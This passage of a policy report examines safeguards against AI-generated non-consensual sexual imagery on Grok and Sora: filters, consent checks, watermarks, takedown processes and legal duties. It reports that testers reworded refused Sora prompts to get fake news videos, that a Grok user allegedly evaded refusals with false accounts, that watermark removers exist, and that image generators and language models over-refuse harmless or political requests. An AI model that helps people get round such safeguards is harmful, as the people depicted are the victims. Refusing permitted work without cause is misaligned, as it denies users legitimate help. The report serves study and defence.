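Researchers have begun to include such chains in safety tests. *UniSAFE* (2026) tests four rounds of editing. The grader receives the result of each round but judges the final picture, regardless of what the user intended. This is a sensible way to detect a harmful result, but for NSII, a platform would also need the photo the user started with.

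Fontana and colleagues used a model to find NSII on X that was in effect a check of this kind, though they ran it only for research. It caught about 98 percent of the cases in their test set and had a false-positive rate of about 2.3 percent in the full data. Its performance is similar to that of the hypothetical 95 percent filter, and anyone can download the model.

The 98 percent figure is probably too high because of how the researchers chose the test set. If 1 percent of the conversations that the model did not flag were NSII, it caught only about 76 percent of NSII conversations. Even so, X could have run a similar model before publishing Grok's replies, and catching three quarters of the remaining cases would have been a large improvement.

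Checking whole conversations has drawbacks too. The platform has to store people's photos and requests for longer, and processing a whole conversation takes more computing power than processing a sentence. Users can also avoid this check by saving a picture and uploading it in a new conversation. A platform could keep a fingerprint of each picture it generates to recognise any that are uploaded again, but it would then have to store even more data.

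### Video and impersonation

A video filter has to examine many pictures and a soundtrack. The first Sora's output filters checked two frames a second, or 40 frames in a 20-second video. If each check had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 4 percent of harmless videos of that length would be blocked. The real share would be smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, but a filter that is accurate enough for single pictures may still block too many harmless videos. Checking fewer frames takes less computing and causes fewer false alarms, but it is more likely to miss something brief.

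OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports, by category, how often the filters missed harmful videos and how often they blocked harmless ones. OpenAI measured this by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model without refusals and testing the filters on the resulting videos. These figures are useful even though the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*.

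| Category | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content using a person's likeness | 98.4 percent | 97.6 percent |
| Sexual content without a person's likeness | 96.0 percent | 96.2 percent |
| Self-harm | 99.7 percent | 94.6 percent |
| Violence and gore | 95.1 percent | 97.0 percent |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5 percent | 98.7 percent |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8 percent | 99.1 percent |

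Results were better on both measures for sexual content with a person's likeness than for sexual content without one. At those rates, the hypothetical feature would let through 480 harmful requests a day and block about 23,300 harmless ones.

OpenAI did not publish a separate rate for impersonation or fraud, which are harder to recognise. A fake video of a chief executive asking for a payment may contain nothing that looks forbidden, and the audio transcript that the filters check does not show whose voice is being imitated. The same video of a protest can be a film scene or, with a false caption, disinformation. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content. For Sora 2, it relied more on limiting whose likeness people could use, and added classifiers for nudity, graphic violence and certain kinds of fraud.

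Still images raise the same difficulty. In the test of Images 2.5, the unsafe share was 0.35 percent for political prompts but 1.64 percent for a mixed category that included fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. A provider could prevent many such fakes by refusing to draw public figures, as OpenAI tried to do with its older DALL·E models. The company dropped that policy for its 2025 image tool to allow satire, education and political speech, and let public figures opt out instead.

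### What companies have reported to Thorn

In April 2024, Thorn and another non-governmental organisation, All Tech Is Human, published a set of principles that covers most of these safeguards. The principles concern child sexual abuse, though Thorn suggests that readers consider them for other harms such as intimate images of adults. They follow a model through three stages:

- Develop: keep CSAM out of the training data, test the model for its ability to produce such material, and build in ways to trace where a picture came from.
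- Deploy: check what users enter and what the model produces, assess models before hosting them, and give other developers information about the risks.
- Maintain: remove harmful models and "undressing" services from platforms and search results, keep looking for abuse, and invest in better protection.

In *Safety by Design*, Portnoff and Simpson (2025) collected reports for Thorn from the 11 companies that had made commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred Thorn to their own public reports. The table summarises some of what the others reported for April 2024 to April 2025.

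| Company | Reported safeguards and results | Gap or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found and reported 859 uploads of CSAM | Had no models that produce images |
| Civitai, which hosts other people's models | Detected 338,292 forbidden prompts and 191 AI-made CSAM images | Its output detectors were 75 to 80 percent accurate |
| Google | Wrote over 19,000 test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024 | Tested only as far as the law allowed |
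| Invoke, an image-generation service | Detected 3,302 forbidden prompts | Had no CSAM checks on uploaded or generated images |
| Meta | Checked AI responses before users saw them | The law limited its tests |
| Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios | Had staff review all its data and output | Had no regular red-teaming |
| Mistral AI | Checked text and images that users sent | Had no detection of CSAM in its models' output |
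| OpenAI | Checked uploads and output, and had staff review every flagged image and video | Gave no counts of detected prompts or images |

Civitai's prompt detector also considers a user's previous prompts. The company showed users almost 1.7 million warnings. That is more than the number of forbidden prompts because Civitai warns users before it has fully established their intent.

These figures count only what companies caught, so they are a poor guide to how much was missed. Civitai's large number of forbidden prompts could reflect many abusers, a sensitive detector or both. Thorn did not audit any of the reports, but it compared some companies' answers with their commitments, which is how the gaps at Invoke and Mistral AI became public. Those gaps are probably the most informative findings, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

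Thorn's summary of the year, *Safety by Design* (2025), warns that general filters for adult content can miss CSAM, and calls for independent evaluation. On 17 December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a more detailed safety protocol, written with the UK AI Security Institute, that covers training, release, hosting and moderation. X introduced Grok's editing button less than two weeks later. Neither X nor xAI was among the 11 companies that had reported to Thorn.

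## Which choices about access, consent and publishing limit misuse?

Filters have to judge every picture, but a platform can also limit misuse without doing so, by deciding who may use the tool, whose photos it accepts and where the results appear. These decisions change the other terms in the volume model: the number of requests, the share that are harmful and the share published.

The table applies these choices to the invented feature, which receives 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these requests, 3 percent are harmful, and a filter blocks 95 percent of the harmful ones. The size of each effect is also invented.

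| Choice | Term it changes | Assumed effect | Harmful posts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Every result is public | 1,500 |
| Private results, or a delay or check before posting | Share published | Falls to one in five | 300 |
| Permission from the person shown, or limits on editing other people's photos | Share that are harmful | Falls to 1 percent | 500 |
| Daily limits, age or identity checks, payment, country blocks or gradual release | Requests | Fall by half | 750 |
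| One choice from each of the three rows above | All three | As above | 50 |
| Switching the feature off | Requests | Fall to zero | 0 |

The figure of 50 is optimistic because it assumes each choice affects abusers and other users equally. If a payment gate halves requests but every abuser pays, the harmful share doubles and the number of harmful posts stays the same. People who want to humiliate someone are probably also more likely than other users to publish the result.

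### Permission from the person shown

OpenAI built a permission system into its Sora app, a social network for AI-generated videos that launched on 30 September 2025. New users recorded themselves from several angles and spoke aloud, according to The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. This gave the app a likeness to put into videos. OpenAI first called the likeness a cameo and later a character. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that users alone would decide who else could use their likeness, and that they could withdraw access at any time. Users could also see and delete any video that contained their likeness, including other people's unpublished drafts.

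General permission to use a person's likeness doesn't cover everything someone might do with it. A woman may let a friend put her in a birthday video and then find herself in a humiliating one. She can delete the draft, but the friend has already seen it and may have saved a copy. OpenAI later offered a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance.

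Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, argues that a platform should check permission at every use, against the purpose and period the person agreed to. In a pilot, Ren gave five AI systems a record of what Ren had permitted and asked whether a fictional company could use pictures of Ren's face. When the prompt stated that every use needed valid permission, the systems approved all 60 permitted requests and none of the 300 others in the main test. When Ren left out the rule and asked for an image brief and caption, they complied with 12 of the 75 requests that lacked permission. The pilot used only one person's face, so it can't show how common such errors are, but it suggests that a platform should give the model an explicit rule as well as the permission record.

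People who have never used the app are harder to protect, because they have no settings to change. For the app's launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people, disallowed video uploads and promised to block videos of real people who had not opted in. An older, stricter rule for its image generator DALL·E, reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), prohibited uploads of all realistic faces, even the user's own.

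A ban on uploading photos of people protects private people much better than famous ones. A model can't produce a recognisable picture of an ordinary accountant unless a user supplies a photo, but it may have learned an actor's face from its training data. A permission system therefore still depends on a filter that recognises famous people.

The drawback is that users can't make a video from a picture of their own family. On 23 March 2026, OpenAI began allowing photos of other people if the user attested that those people had consented. It applied stricter content rules to these videos than to those made with characters. An attestation may make some users hesitate and gives the platform a clear reason to punish those who lie, but users can still lie. Sora closed about five weeks later, so there is little evidence of how well this worked.

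A social network such as X could let its tool edit only the user's own photos and those of people who have opted in. An opt-out system, like the one Meta briefly used, lets strangers edit the photos of everyone who has never heard of the feature. Users can get around an opt-in rule by saving someone else's photo and uploading it as their own. The platform could catch some of these uploads by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of photos that other accounts have already posted, but it would miss photos from elsewhere.

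### Between the finished picture and the public

Sora put a video in its public feed only if the user chose to post it. This default barely inconveniences legitimate users, and someone who gets an offensive result from an innocent request can discard it. It also allows a second check with a different standard. OpenAI applied stricter limits to videos in Sora's feed than to those users kept to themselves.

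Users can still share private results elsewhere, and the victim may not know the results exist. Sora's rule about drafts addressed this only for people who had registered a likeness.

A delay before publication reduces harm only if someone uses the time to check the picture or object to it. For example, if the person whose photo the tool edited has an account on the platform, the platform can notify them and let them refuse publication. Some people would not want to be sent a sexual fake of themselves, so the notice should describe the edit without including the picture.

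Platforms can also have people review pictures, but this is expensive. At ten seconds per picture, checking 1,000,000 pictures a day takes about 2,800 hours, or nearly 350 eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 5 percent that a classifier rates most doubtful takes about 17 shifts. A large platform can afford that, but its reviewers then see only the pictures the classifier selects.

### Limits on who may use the tool, and how often

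A daily limit restricts how many pictures one account can make. Sora had default daily limits for teenagers, according to *OpenAI's Sora 2 lets users insert themselves into AI videos with sound*. Such limits are good at preventing one person from flooding a victim with edits, but they are less useful against patient abusers. The nine most active users in the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected on X averaged about one confirmed case a day each, far below an ordinary limit of, say, 20 pictures a day, though they may have made many more outside the sample. A limit on refused requests would affect them more and rarely affect anyone else.

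Age checks can keep children away from a tool or give them a stricter version of it, which matters because some abusers are pupils who target classmates. OpenAI barred children under 13 from Sora and applied tighter filters to users who might be under 18. Checking the user's age does not protect a child from an adult, so OpenAI also applied tighter filters when an uploaded picture seemed to show a minor. Platforms that only ask for a date of birth will get many false answers, while those that demand documents have to store sensitive data.

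An identity check mainly deters misuse, since users may behave better when they know the platform can name them. It also makes it harder for banned users to return. However, it burdens people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those hiding from a violent partner, and a data breach could expose them.

Charging for access reduces the number of users and makes those who remain easier to trace. But the platform then earns money from misuse, as critics of X's paywall pointed out, and loses a customer when it bans a paying abuser. Paying can also make videos harder to trace. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported that Sora's "pro" subscribers could download some videos without the visible watermark. A platform could get much of the benefit without earning money from misuse by verifying a payment card and charging nothing, though this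 would exclude people who have no card.

Blocking a feature in one country stops requests from that country, which is useful when national law forbids the feature or the platform has no moderators who speak the local language. But abusers and victims can live in different countries. When Indonesia blocked Grok, a user in another country could still edit an Indonesian woman's photo, and her friends abroad could still see the result. Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). To protect people in a country, a platform would have to refuse edits of their photos wherever the request came from, which requires knowing where the people in the photos live.

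### What happened on Sora

A gradual release limits the damage from a flaw because fewer people can misuse the feature while the provider is still fixing it. OpenAI released Sora by invitation, but an invite-only group can still be very large. The app had 100,000 downloads on its first day, according to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures in Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). It reached a million within five days. The invitations also limited who could make videos but not who could watch them, because users reposted the videos on other networks.

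In the best-known early misuse of Sora, users made realistic videos of dead public figures, including Princess Diana, Malcolm X, Kurt Cobain and Martin Luther King Jr., who was shown stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things. Robin Williams's daughter asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. OpenAI had said in its system card that Sora would not generate public figures from text, and it made no exception there for historical figures. A strict consent rule would have prevented all these videos, because dead people cannot consent by recording a cameo.

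Within days of Sora's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would be able to opt in instead of having to object. By 17 October, while the app was still invite-only, OpenAI had blocked Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness at his estate's request. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reports that the company defended depictions of historical figures in general on free-speech grounds but let other estates ask for the same treatment. This opt-out protects only people who have someone to make the request. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes that the company cracked down only after an outcry from families and an actors' union.

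Sora videos also showed living people without their permission. The actor Bryan Cranston found his face and voice in some of them, although he had not opted in. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. This failure and the one involving King need different remedies, because OpenAI's rule left out a group of people that included King, but it did cover Cranston and the software failed to enforce it.

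Fake news events were a further problem, and consent could do little about them. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested the app for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They took 20 false claims that had recently spread online, leaving out those about named public officials, and asked Sora for a video of each. Sora produced 16 of the videos, including one of a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and one of a toddler in the custody of immigration officers. Such videos can show invented people, so the app has nobody's permission to check.

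The testers got 11 of the 16 videos on their first request. After a refusal, they rephrased the request up to twice, which worked for five of the remaining nine claims. With only 20 claims, the true success rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Every request in the sample was an attempt to deceive, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary users made such videos.

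The same testers found that Sora rejected prompts naming Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October it produced a lookalike from a description of his role. Similar attempts failed on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in less than a week, although the testers could not tell why the result had changed.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, one day after it published the new rule on family photos, and shut it down the next month. The company cited growing demand for computing power and said the team would focus on robotics research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The app had already dropped out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States by January. The closure is therefore poor evidence that consent systems are unworkable or that misuse drove OpenAI out of the business.

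### The off switch

Switching a feature off is the only choice that stops all new harm from it, including harm from misuse that nobody understands yet. But someone has to decide to do it, usually while the feature is popular. A platform is more likely to act if it can switch off parts of a feature separately. OpenAI could block King's likeness and leave the rest of Sora running. X could have disabled edits of other people's photos while still letting users generate landscapes.

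An off switch for a generator needs to cover every way of reaching the model. X's January limits left Grok's own app and website open, and OpenAI offered Sora to outside developers as well as through its app. Switching off a generator also does not remove pictures that people have already saved.

### Watermarks and records of origin

Sora's launch promises included several ways to mark a video as AI-generated. A visible watermark is a logo shown on the video. An invisible watermark is a slight pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect. A signed record of origin is information attached to the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the main standard for such records, C2PA, also marketed as Content Credentials. The software that makes or edits a picture writes down what it did, ties the record to the file cryptographically and signs it. Anyone can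 check who signed the record and whether someone has tampered with it.

A network can detect these marks on upload and label the picture for viewers, and an investigator can use them to trace the picture to the tool or sometimes the user. Many of Sora's later watermarks included the creator's name. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could match a video to Sora even without a mark.

Reposting a file usually removes its signed record. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained a record, and uploaded it to eight large platforms in October 2025, all of which removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Screenshots also remove the record. A file without one may therefore be a real photo or a fake whose record was removed.

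Platforms have since become better at labelling AI-generated content, though from a low level. In autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated pictures and videos on five platforms as an audit. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new items, as reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of their items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Some failures came from poor coordination. For example, Pinterest recognised OpenAI's records but not Google's, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*.

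Visible watermarks survive reposting better, but people can deliberately remove them. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that removed them from Sora videos, and the three it tested took seconds. Viewers also overlook watermarks. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that appeared to show police pepper-spraying protesters. The videos received millions of views with the logo intact, and many users seemed to believe them.

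Invisible watermarks are the most durable of the three, with mixed results:

- Google's SynthID was still readable in a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots and shared them on several platforms, as The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported in July 2026.
- In a Reuters test that month, Meta's detector recognised all 40 original pictures from Muse Image but missed 55 percent of them after cropping, according to Hiru News' *Meta’s AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026).
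- TrustMark, an openly available watermark, survived resizing in 903 of 1,097 pictures, or 82 percent, in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026).

Detectors can also report watermarks that aren't there. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found that TrustMark's detectors reported a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of unmarked pictures, depending on the version. At those rates, a platform with 1,000,000 unmarked uploads a day would get 59,000 to 153,000 false alarms daily. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the specific hidden message the verifier expects, because a detector that accepts any message is more likely to report a false match by chance. If the message matches, the verifier can use the watermark to find a stored copy of the picture's lost origin record.

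Members of the public often have no way to check whether content is AI-generated. In August 2026, after new transparency rules took effect in California and the EU, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies. Seven seemed to have no public detector. Only one of the available detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator. OpenAI's public tool checks pictures and sound but not video, according to EBU (2026), so it can't directly check a Sora video.

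Even perfect marks would do little for someone whose consent a user ignored. They change none of the terms in the generator formula, except perhaps by deterring users who fear being traced. A label can correct a false news story because that harm depends on people believing it, but a sexual fake of a colleague humiliates her even when everyone knows a computer made it. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, that a picture's source can be known even when nobody knows whether the person shown gave permission.

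AI systems can mistake a record of a picture's origin for permission to use it. In another part of Ren's pilot, the systems had no record of permission and should have asked for one. Without an origin record, they approved none of 29 requests. With a record describing where the picture came from, they approved 5 of 30, and when the record also named the company as the file's copyright holder, they approved 8 of 30. All 13 wrongly approved requests used an AI-generated portrait of Ren, though only half the requests in each group did. Some systems apparently treated a synthetic portrait as no longer showing a real person. A platform that adds origin records should therefore test whether they weaken its consent checks.

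### Reporting and removal from the first day

Some harmful pictures will get through, so the platform needs a way to handle complaints when the feature opens, to reduce the share that are not removed in time. Sora let users report any video, profile or comment from inside the app. This is a sensible start, but victims may have no account, and at Sora's launch they could not get one without an invitation. A public form that requires no account would solve this.

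The team can rehearse the process before launch with harmless pictures. A tester reports one picture, and the team measures how long it takes to remove it, every identical copy and anything else the tool made from the same photo. The test should also check whether the tool then refuses the photo, and whether the platform blocks a cropped copy when someone uploads it. If any step needs software that engineers haven't written yet, the platform can delay the launch so that victims don't have to wait for it.

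Complaints can continue after a feature closes. When OpenAI shut down Sora, civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for continuing harms, according to a summary published with an excerpt from *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026). Videos that users had downloaded could still spread, and OpenAI's internal search tools might still have helped to trace them. A provider can keep its complaint form open and retain its records of generated content for a fixed period after closure, with strict limits on who may see the records.

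## Should platforms have to anticipate misuse, and how much protection is reasonable?

Filters, consent rules and complaint forms all cost money, cause delays or block some harmless requests. Hardly anyone objects when a platform adopts such safeguards voluntarily, but people disagree about whether it should have to adopt them before launch, and how much protection it owes to people who never use the tool.

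### The case for a duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This "cheapest cost avoider" then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

Three parties could prevent a sexual fake made with a built-in feature. The woman in the photo could avoid posting pictures of herself, but that is a large sacrifice, and it fails as soon as a friend posts one. The user could choose not to request the fake, which takes no effort, so on a literal reading the user is the cheapest avoider. But the law can influence users only by finding and punishing them, which is expensive when thousands of them live in different countries and often use false names. The platform can act on all of them at once. In the invented example, one filter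 stops 28,500 of the 30,000 harmful requests made each day.

The platform also knows the most about how people try to abuse its tool, because only it has both the refused requests and the successful ones. It earns money from the feature through subscriptions or advertising. If it never pays for the harm, the feature can be profitable even when the harm to other people is greater than the earnings.

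Drivers accept some danger from each other because they all want to drive, but a woman whose photo a stranger alters with an AI tool never agreed to the risk and gets nothing in return. Removal comes too late to protect her. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, quote a lawyer who called removal under the Take It Down Act "not really a remedy", because it follows the harm and leaves the work to the victim. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, European data-protection authorities treat making such a picture as a possible unlawful use of the person's data, so the wrong can begin before anyone posts it.

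### Is the user to blame?

xAI's position is that the person who asks for an illegal picture is the wrongdoer. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make CSAM, one of the first such suits by an AI company against its own user. At the same time, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out, xAI was defending itself in several courts against people who argued that the developer was responsible.

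According to the newsletter Deepfake Watch, the complaint stresses that Grok repeatedly refused the man, who allegedly opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording his requests. If so, he was a determined offender, and no reasonable filter stops everyone like him. But this doesn't help xAI defend the launch of Grok's editing button, when simple requests were enough.

xAI also gave figures for its enforcement. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reports that the company had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports of suspected CSAM to the US clearing house, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The final rate will probably be higher, because some investigations are unfinished and several reports can concern one person. Even so, most people who make such requests have little reason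 to expect an arrest, and these figures don't cover sexual fakes of adults.

A platform can still be at fault when a user is to blame. A hotel that gives a room key to anyone who asks is careless, even though the thief is guilty of the theft. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), a law journal article published four months before the launch, argued that suing companies works better than pursuing each user, because filters stop harm at its source. The threat of a lawsuit might also make a company add filters earlier.

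The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, would rather the government enforce existing law and leave safeguards to companies. FIRE's *Did Grok break the law?* notes that prosecutors can already charge people who make child sexual abuse material depicting real children, and that victims can sue users and, in limited cases, developers. It argues that public pressure, damage to xAI's reputation and possible lawsuits will lead to better safeguards, and that relying on them is less dangerous than giving the government power over speech.

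The events of January 2026 partly support this. X restricted Grok within about two weeks of the surge, but DiResta and Szóka credit foreign regulators as well as sustained public outrage for the change. Public pressure starts only after people have seen the harm, so it could have protected the first victims only if xAI had feared it in advance.

### Would a duty threaten lawful speech?

Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, argues more generally against liability for what chatbots write. American courts have refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide responsible for readers who ate poisonous mushrooms, or a musician responsible for a listener's suicide. Tone accepts that manufacturers should be liable for defective cars, because they can find, prevent and insure against defects better than buyers can. But Tone argues that words are different, because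 readers can judge them for themselves and speakers cannot foresee everything readers will do. A newspaper can check every sentence before printing it, but an AI developer would have to use imprecise tools that might block whole subjects.

This argument is persuasive when a user asks how to fix a roof and gets bad advice. It is much less persuasive for NSII, where the injured person is not the reader. A woman cannot protect herself by being sceptical of a fake picture of herself. A platform does not have to predict a long chain of events either, because the picture is itself the harm. Tone also acknowledges that repeated warnings could make harm easier to foresee, and X had received many by December 2025.

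In response to Musk's complaint about censorship, DiResta and Szóka distinguish the claim that a platform has suppressed content from the claims that the suppression is illegal or that it violates the values behind free speech. A filter that refuses a sexual fake suppresses content, but a private company's filter doesn't violate the First Amendment, which limits only the government, and X's rules already banned non-consensual sexual images. DiResta and Szóka also warn that heavy penalties for every missed image would make platforms remove lawful material, which is a good argument for requiring reasonable care instead of perfect results.

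Most uses of a general tool are harmless, and a duty to anticipate misuse could discourage companies from offering it at all. About 97 percent of the Grok image conversations that Fontana and colleagues examined contained no confirmed NSII. But a platform can usually restrict the dangerous function and keep the rest. When senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, DiResta and Szóka noted that removal would also have cut off lawful speech, while X could have solved the problem by suspending image editing.

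### What filters block by mistake

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often image generators refuse harmless prompts. They used 1,800 harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a scene of destruction in a video game, and 1,785 harmful prompts. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or generated a harmless image.

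| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 percent | 19.5 percent |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5 percent | 67.4 percent |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 percent | 57.5 percent |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 percent | 62.2 percent |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 percent | 82.5 percent |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, but DALL-E 3's developer interface did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures. Those two could presumably have reduced one kind of error without increasing the other. For sexual content, the four commercial options handled at least 99.5 percent of harmful prompts safely but refused between 34 and 68 percent of harmless ones.

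These rates are far higher than ordinary users would experience, because the tests used prompts chosen as likely to cause refusals. The systems also date from 2023 and 2024. But requests near the boundary of what is allowed are the ones that matter to artists and educators, so a low average refusal rate can hide a serious problem for them.

The choice of filter matters for text as well. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 models that screen what language models receive and write. Some, including the ShieldGemma series, blocked safe content far more often than they missed harmful content. Some of the best models also failed badly against particular attacks, so a platform cannot assume a filter is protective just because it blocks a lot.

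Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten commercial language models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of requests about more permissive ones. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised other leaders by name. The Board used few prompts and could not determine the cause, but the pattern is worrying because people under restrictive governments may need such flyers most. The Board recommends telling users when a law or company policy has affected an answer.

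In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), queer artists found that moderation in GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 limited their depictions of bodies, sex and politics. The study recommends that developers support consent instead of banning sexual content, for example by letting users opt in to weaker moderation. Such an opt-in should cover only depictions of fictional people or of real people who have agreed to be depicted, because a user cannot consent for someone else.

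The evidence is therefore a strong argument against broad duties to block sexual or political content, but less so against a narrow duty to stop users from sexualising real people without permission, which would not affect most art, sex education or news. Satire is the hardest exception. A platform might allow a cartoon of a president in his underwear but refuse a realistic sexual image of him. By the rough figures from Fontana and colleagues, about 5 percent of targets were politicians, so a rule that exempted all politicians would still protect most victims.

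### Would only large companies be able to comply?

Some costs of a safeguard hardly depend on the number of users. Suppose a filter costs $500,000 a year to design, test and maintain. The hypothetical feature would stop about 10.4 million harmful requests a year, at about 5 cents each. A start-up with a thousandth of the traffic would stop about 10,400, at about $48 each. A duty to provide such safeguards could therefore push small companies out of the market and leave users dependent on a few large ones.

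But $48 is a modest price for preventing a sexual fake. A small platform has fewer victims, but each suffers as much as a victim on a large one. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by letting small companies use cheaper methods, such as relying on a supplier's tested filters or not accepting photos of people. The objection also doesn't apply to X or the other large platforms that now dominate the debate.

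### Would users simply go elsewhere?

If everyone a platform refuses makes the same picture elsewhere, the safeguard inconveniences honest users and protects hardly anyone. The study of three forums by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro gives this objection some support. After the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025 and Mr. Deepfakes closed, one forum's section for sexual fakes received an average of 737 more posts a week than expected, and a request board on 4chan received about 3,294 more. On the third forum, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, but those tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly.

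The 4chan result is the least certain. The site had been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote, and the researchers had only nine other boards for comparison, too few to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A bigger limitation is that the study did not test safeguards in a generator. It also did not test enforced removal, because the data end in September 2025 and platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process the Act requires. The researchers found no evidence that the three sites were taking fakes down, and one site appears to ignore removal requests. The study therefore shows only that passing a law and losing one large site did not reduce activity on other sites.

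Migration probably explains only part of the increase, and demand may have been growing anyway. The forum that gained 737 posts a week began to pull ahead in mid-March, before the vote. Its gain was also more than five times the roughly 134 posts a week that Mr. Deepfakes averaged over its seven years.

People who cannot make fakes themselves also have alternatives. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86 percent asked others to make a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) found that more skilled users on 4chan shared 156 files for adapting image models to depict 141 female celebrities, while less skilled users on Reddit shared links to 54 commercial apps that undress people in photos. A user whom Grok refuses may therefore turn to an app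 or a stranger without having to run an open model.

Both alternatives take more effort than replying to a photo on X, so people acting on impulse are less likely to switch than regular visitors to such forums are. A safeguard can be worthwhile even if most users switch.

### The Hand formula

In the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A precaution is due when:

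B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant on board during working hours.

For the invented feature, the main burden of the filter is the 19,400 harmless requests it blocks each day, and the benefit is the 28,500 harmful requests it stops. If b is the cost of one wrongly blocked request and h is the harm from one harmful request that succeeds, the filter is due when:

19,400 × b < 28,500 × h

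If stopping a harmful request and blocking a harmless one count equally, the filter is worthwhile. If the harmful request counts half as much, the benefit falls to 14,250 and the filter is not worthwhile. That weight might be right for a rule against rude slogans, especially if the filter also blocked news photos. If the harmful request counts 100 times as much, the benefit is 2,850,000 and the filter is clearly worthwhile. The filter breaks even at a weight of about 0.7, and computing costs barely change that. At a tenth of a cent per check, they come to $1,000 a day, or less than 4 cents for each harmful request stopped.

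The break-even weight rises when the harm is rarer, when users go elsewhere or when the platform already has a filter. In the table, the extra filters make their mistakes independently.

| Situation | Harm prevented (requests a day) | Harmless requests blocked | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter, 3 percent of requests harmful | 28,500 | 19,400 | 0.7 |
| First filter, 0.3 percent harmful | 2,850 | 19,940 | 7 |
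| First filter, 3 percent harmful, nine in ten blocked users succeed elsewhere | 2,850 | 19,400 | 7 |
| Adding a second filter | 1,425 | 19,012 | 13 |
| Adding a third filter | 71 | 18,632 | 261 |

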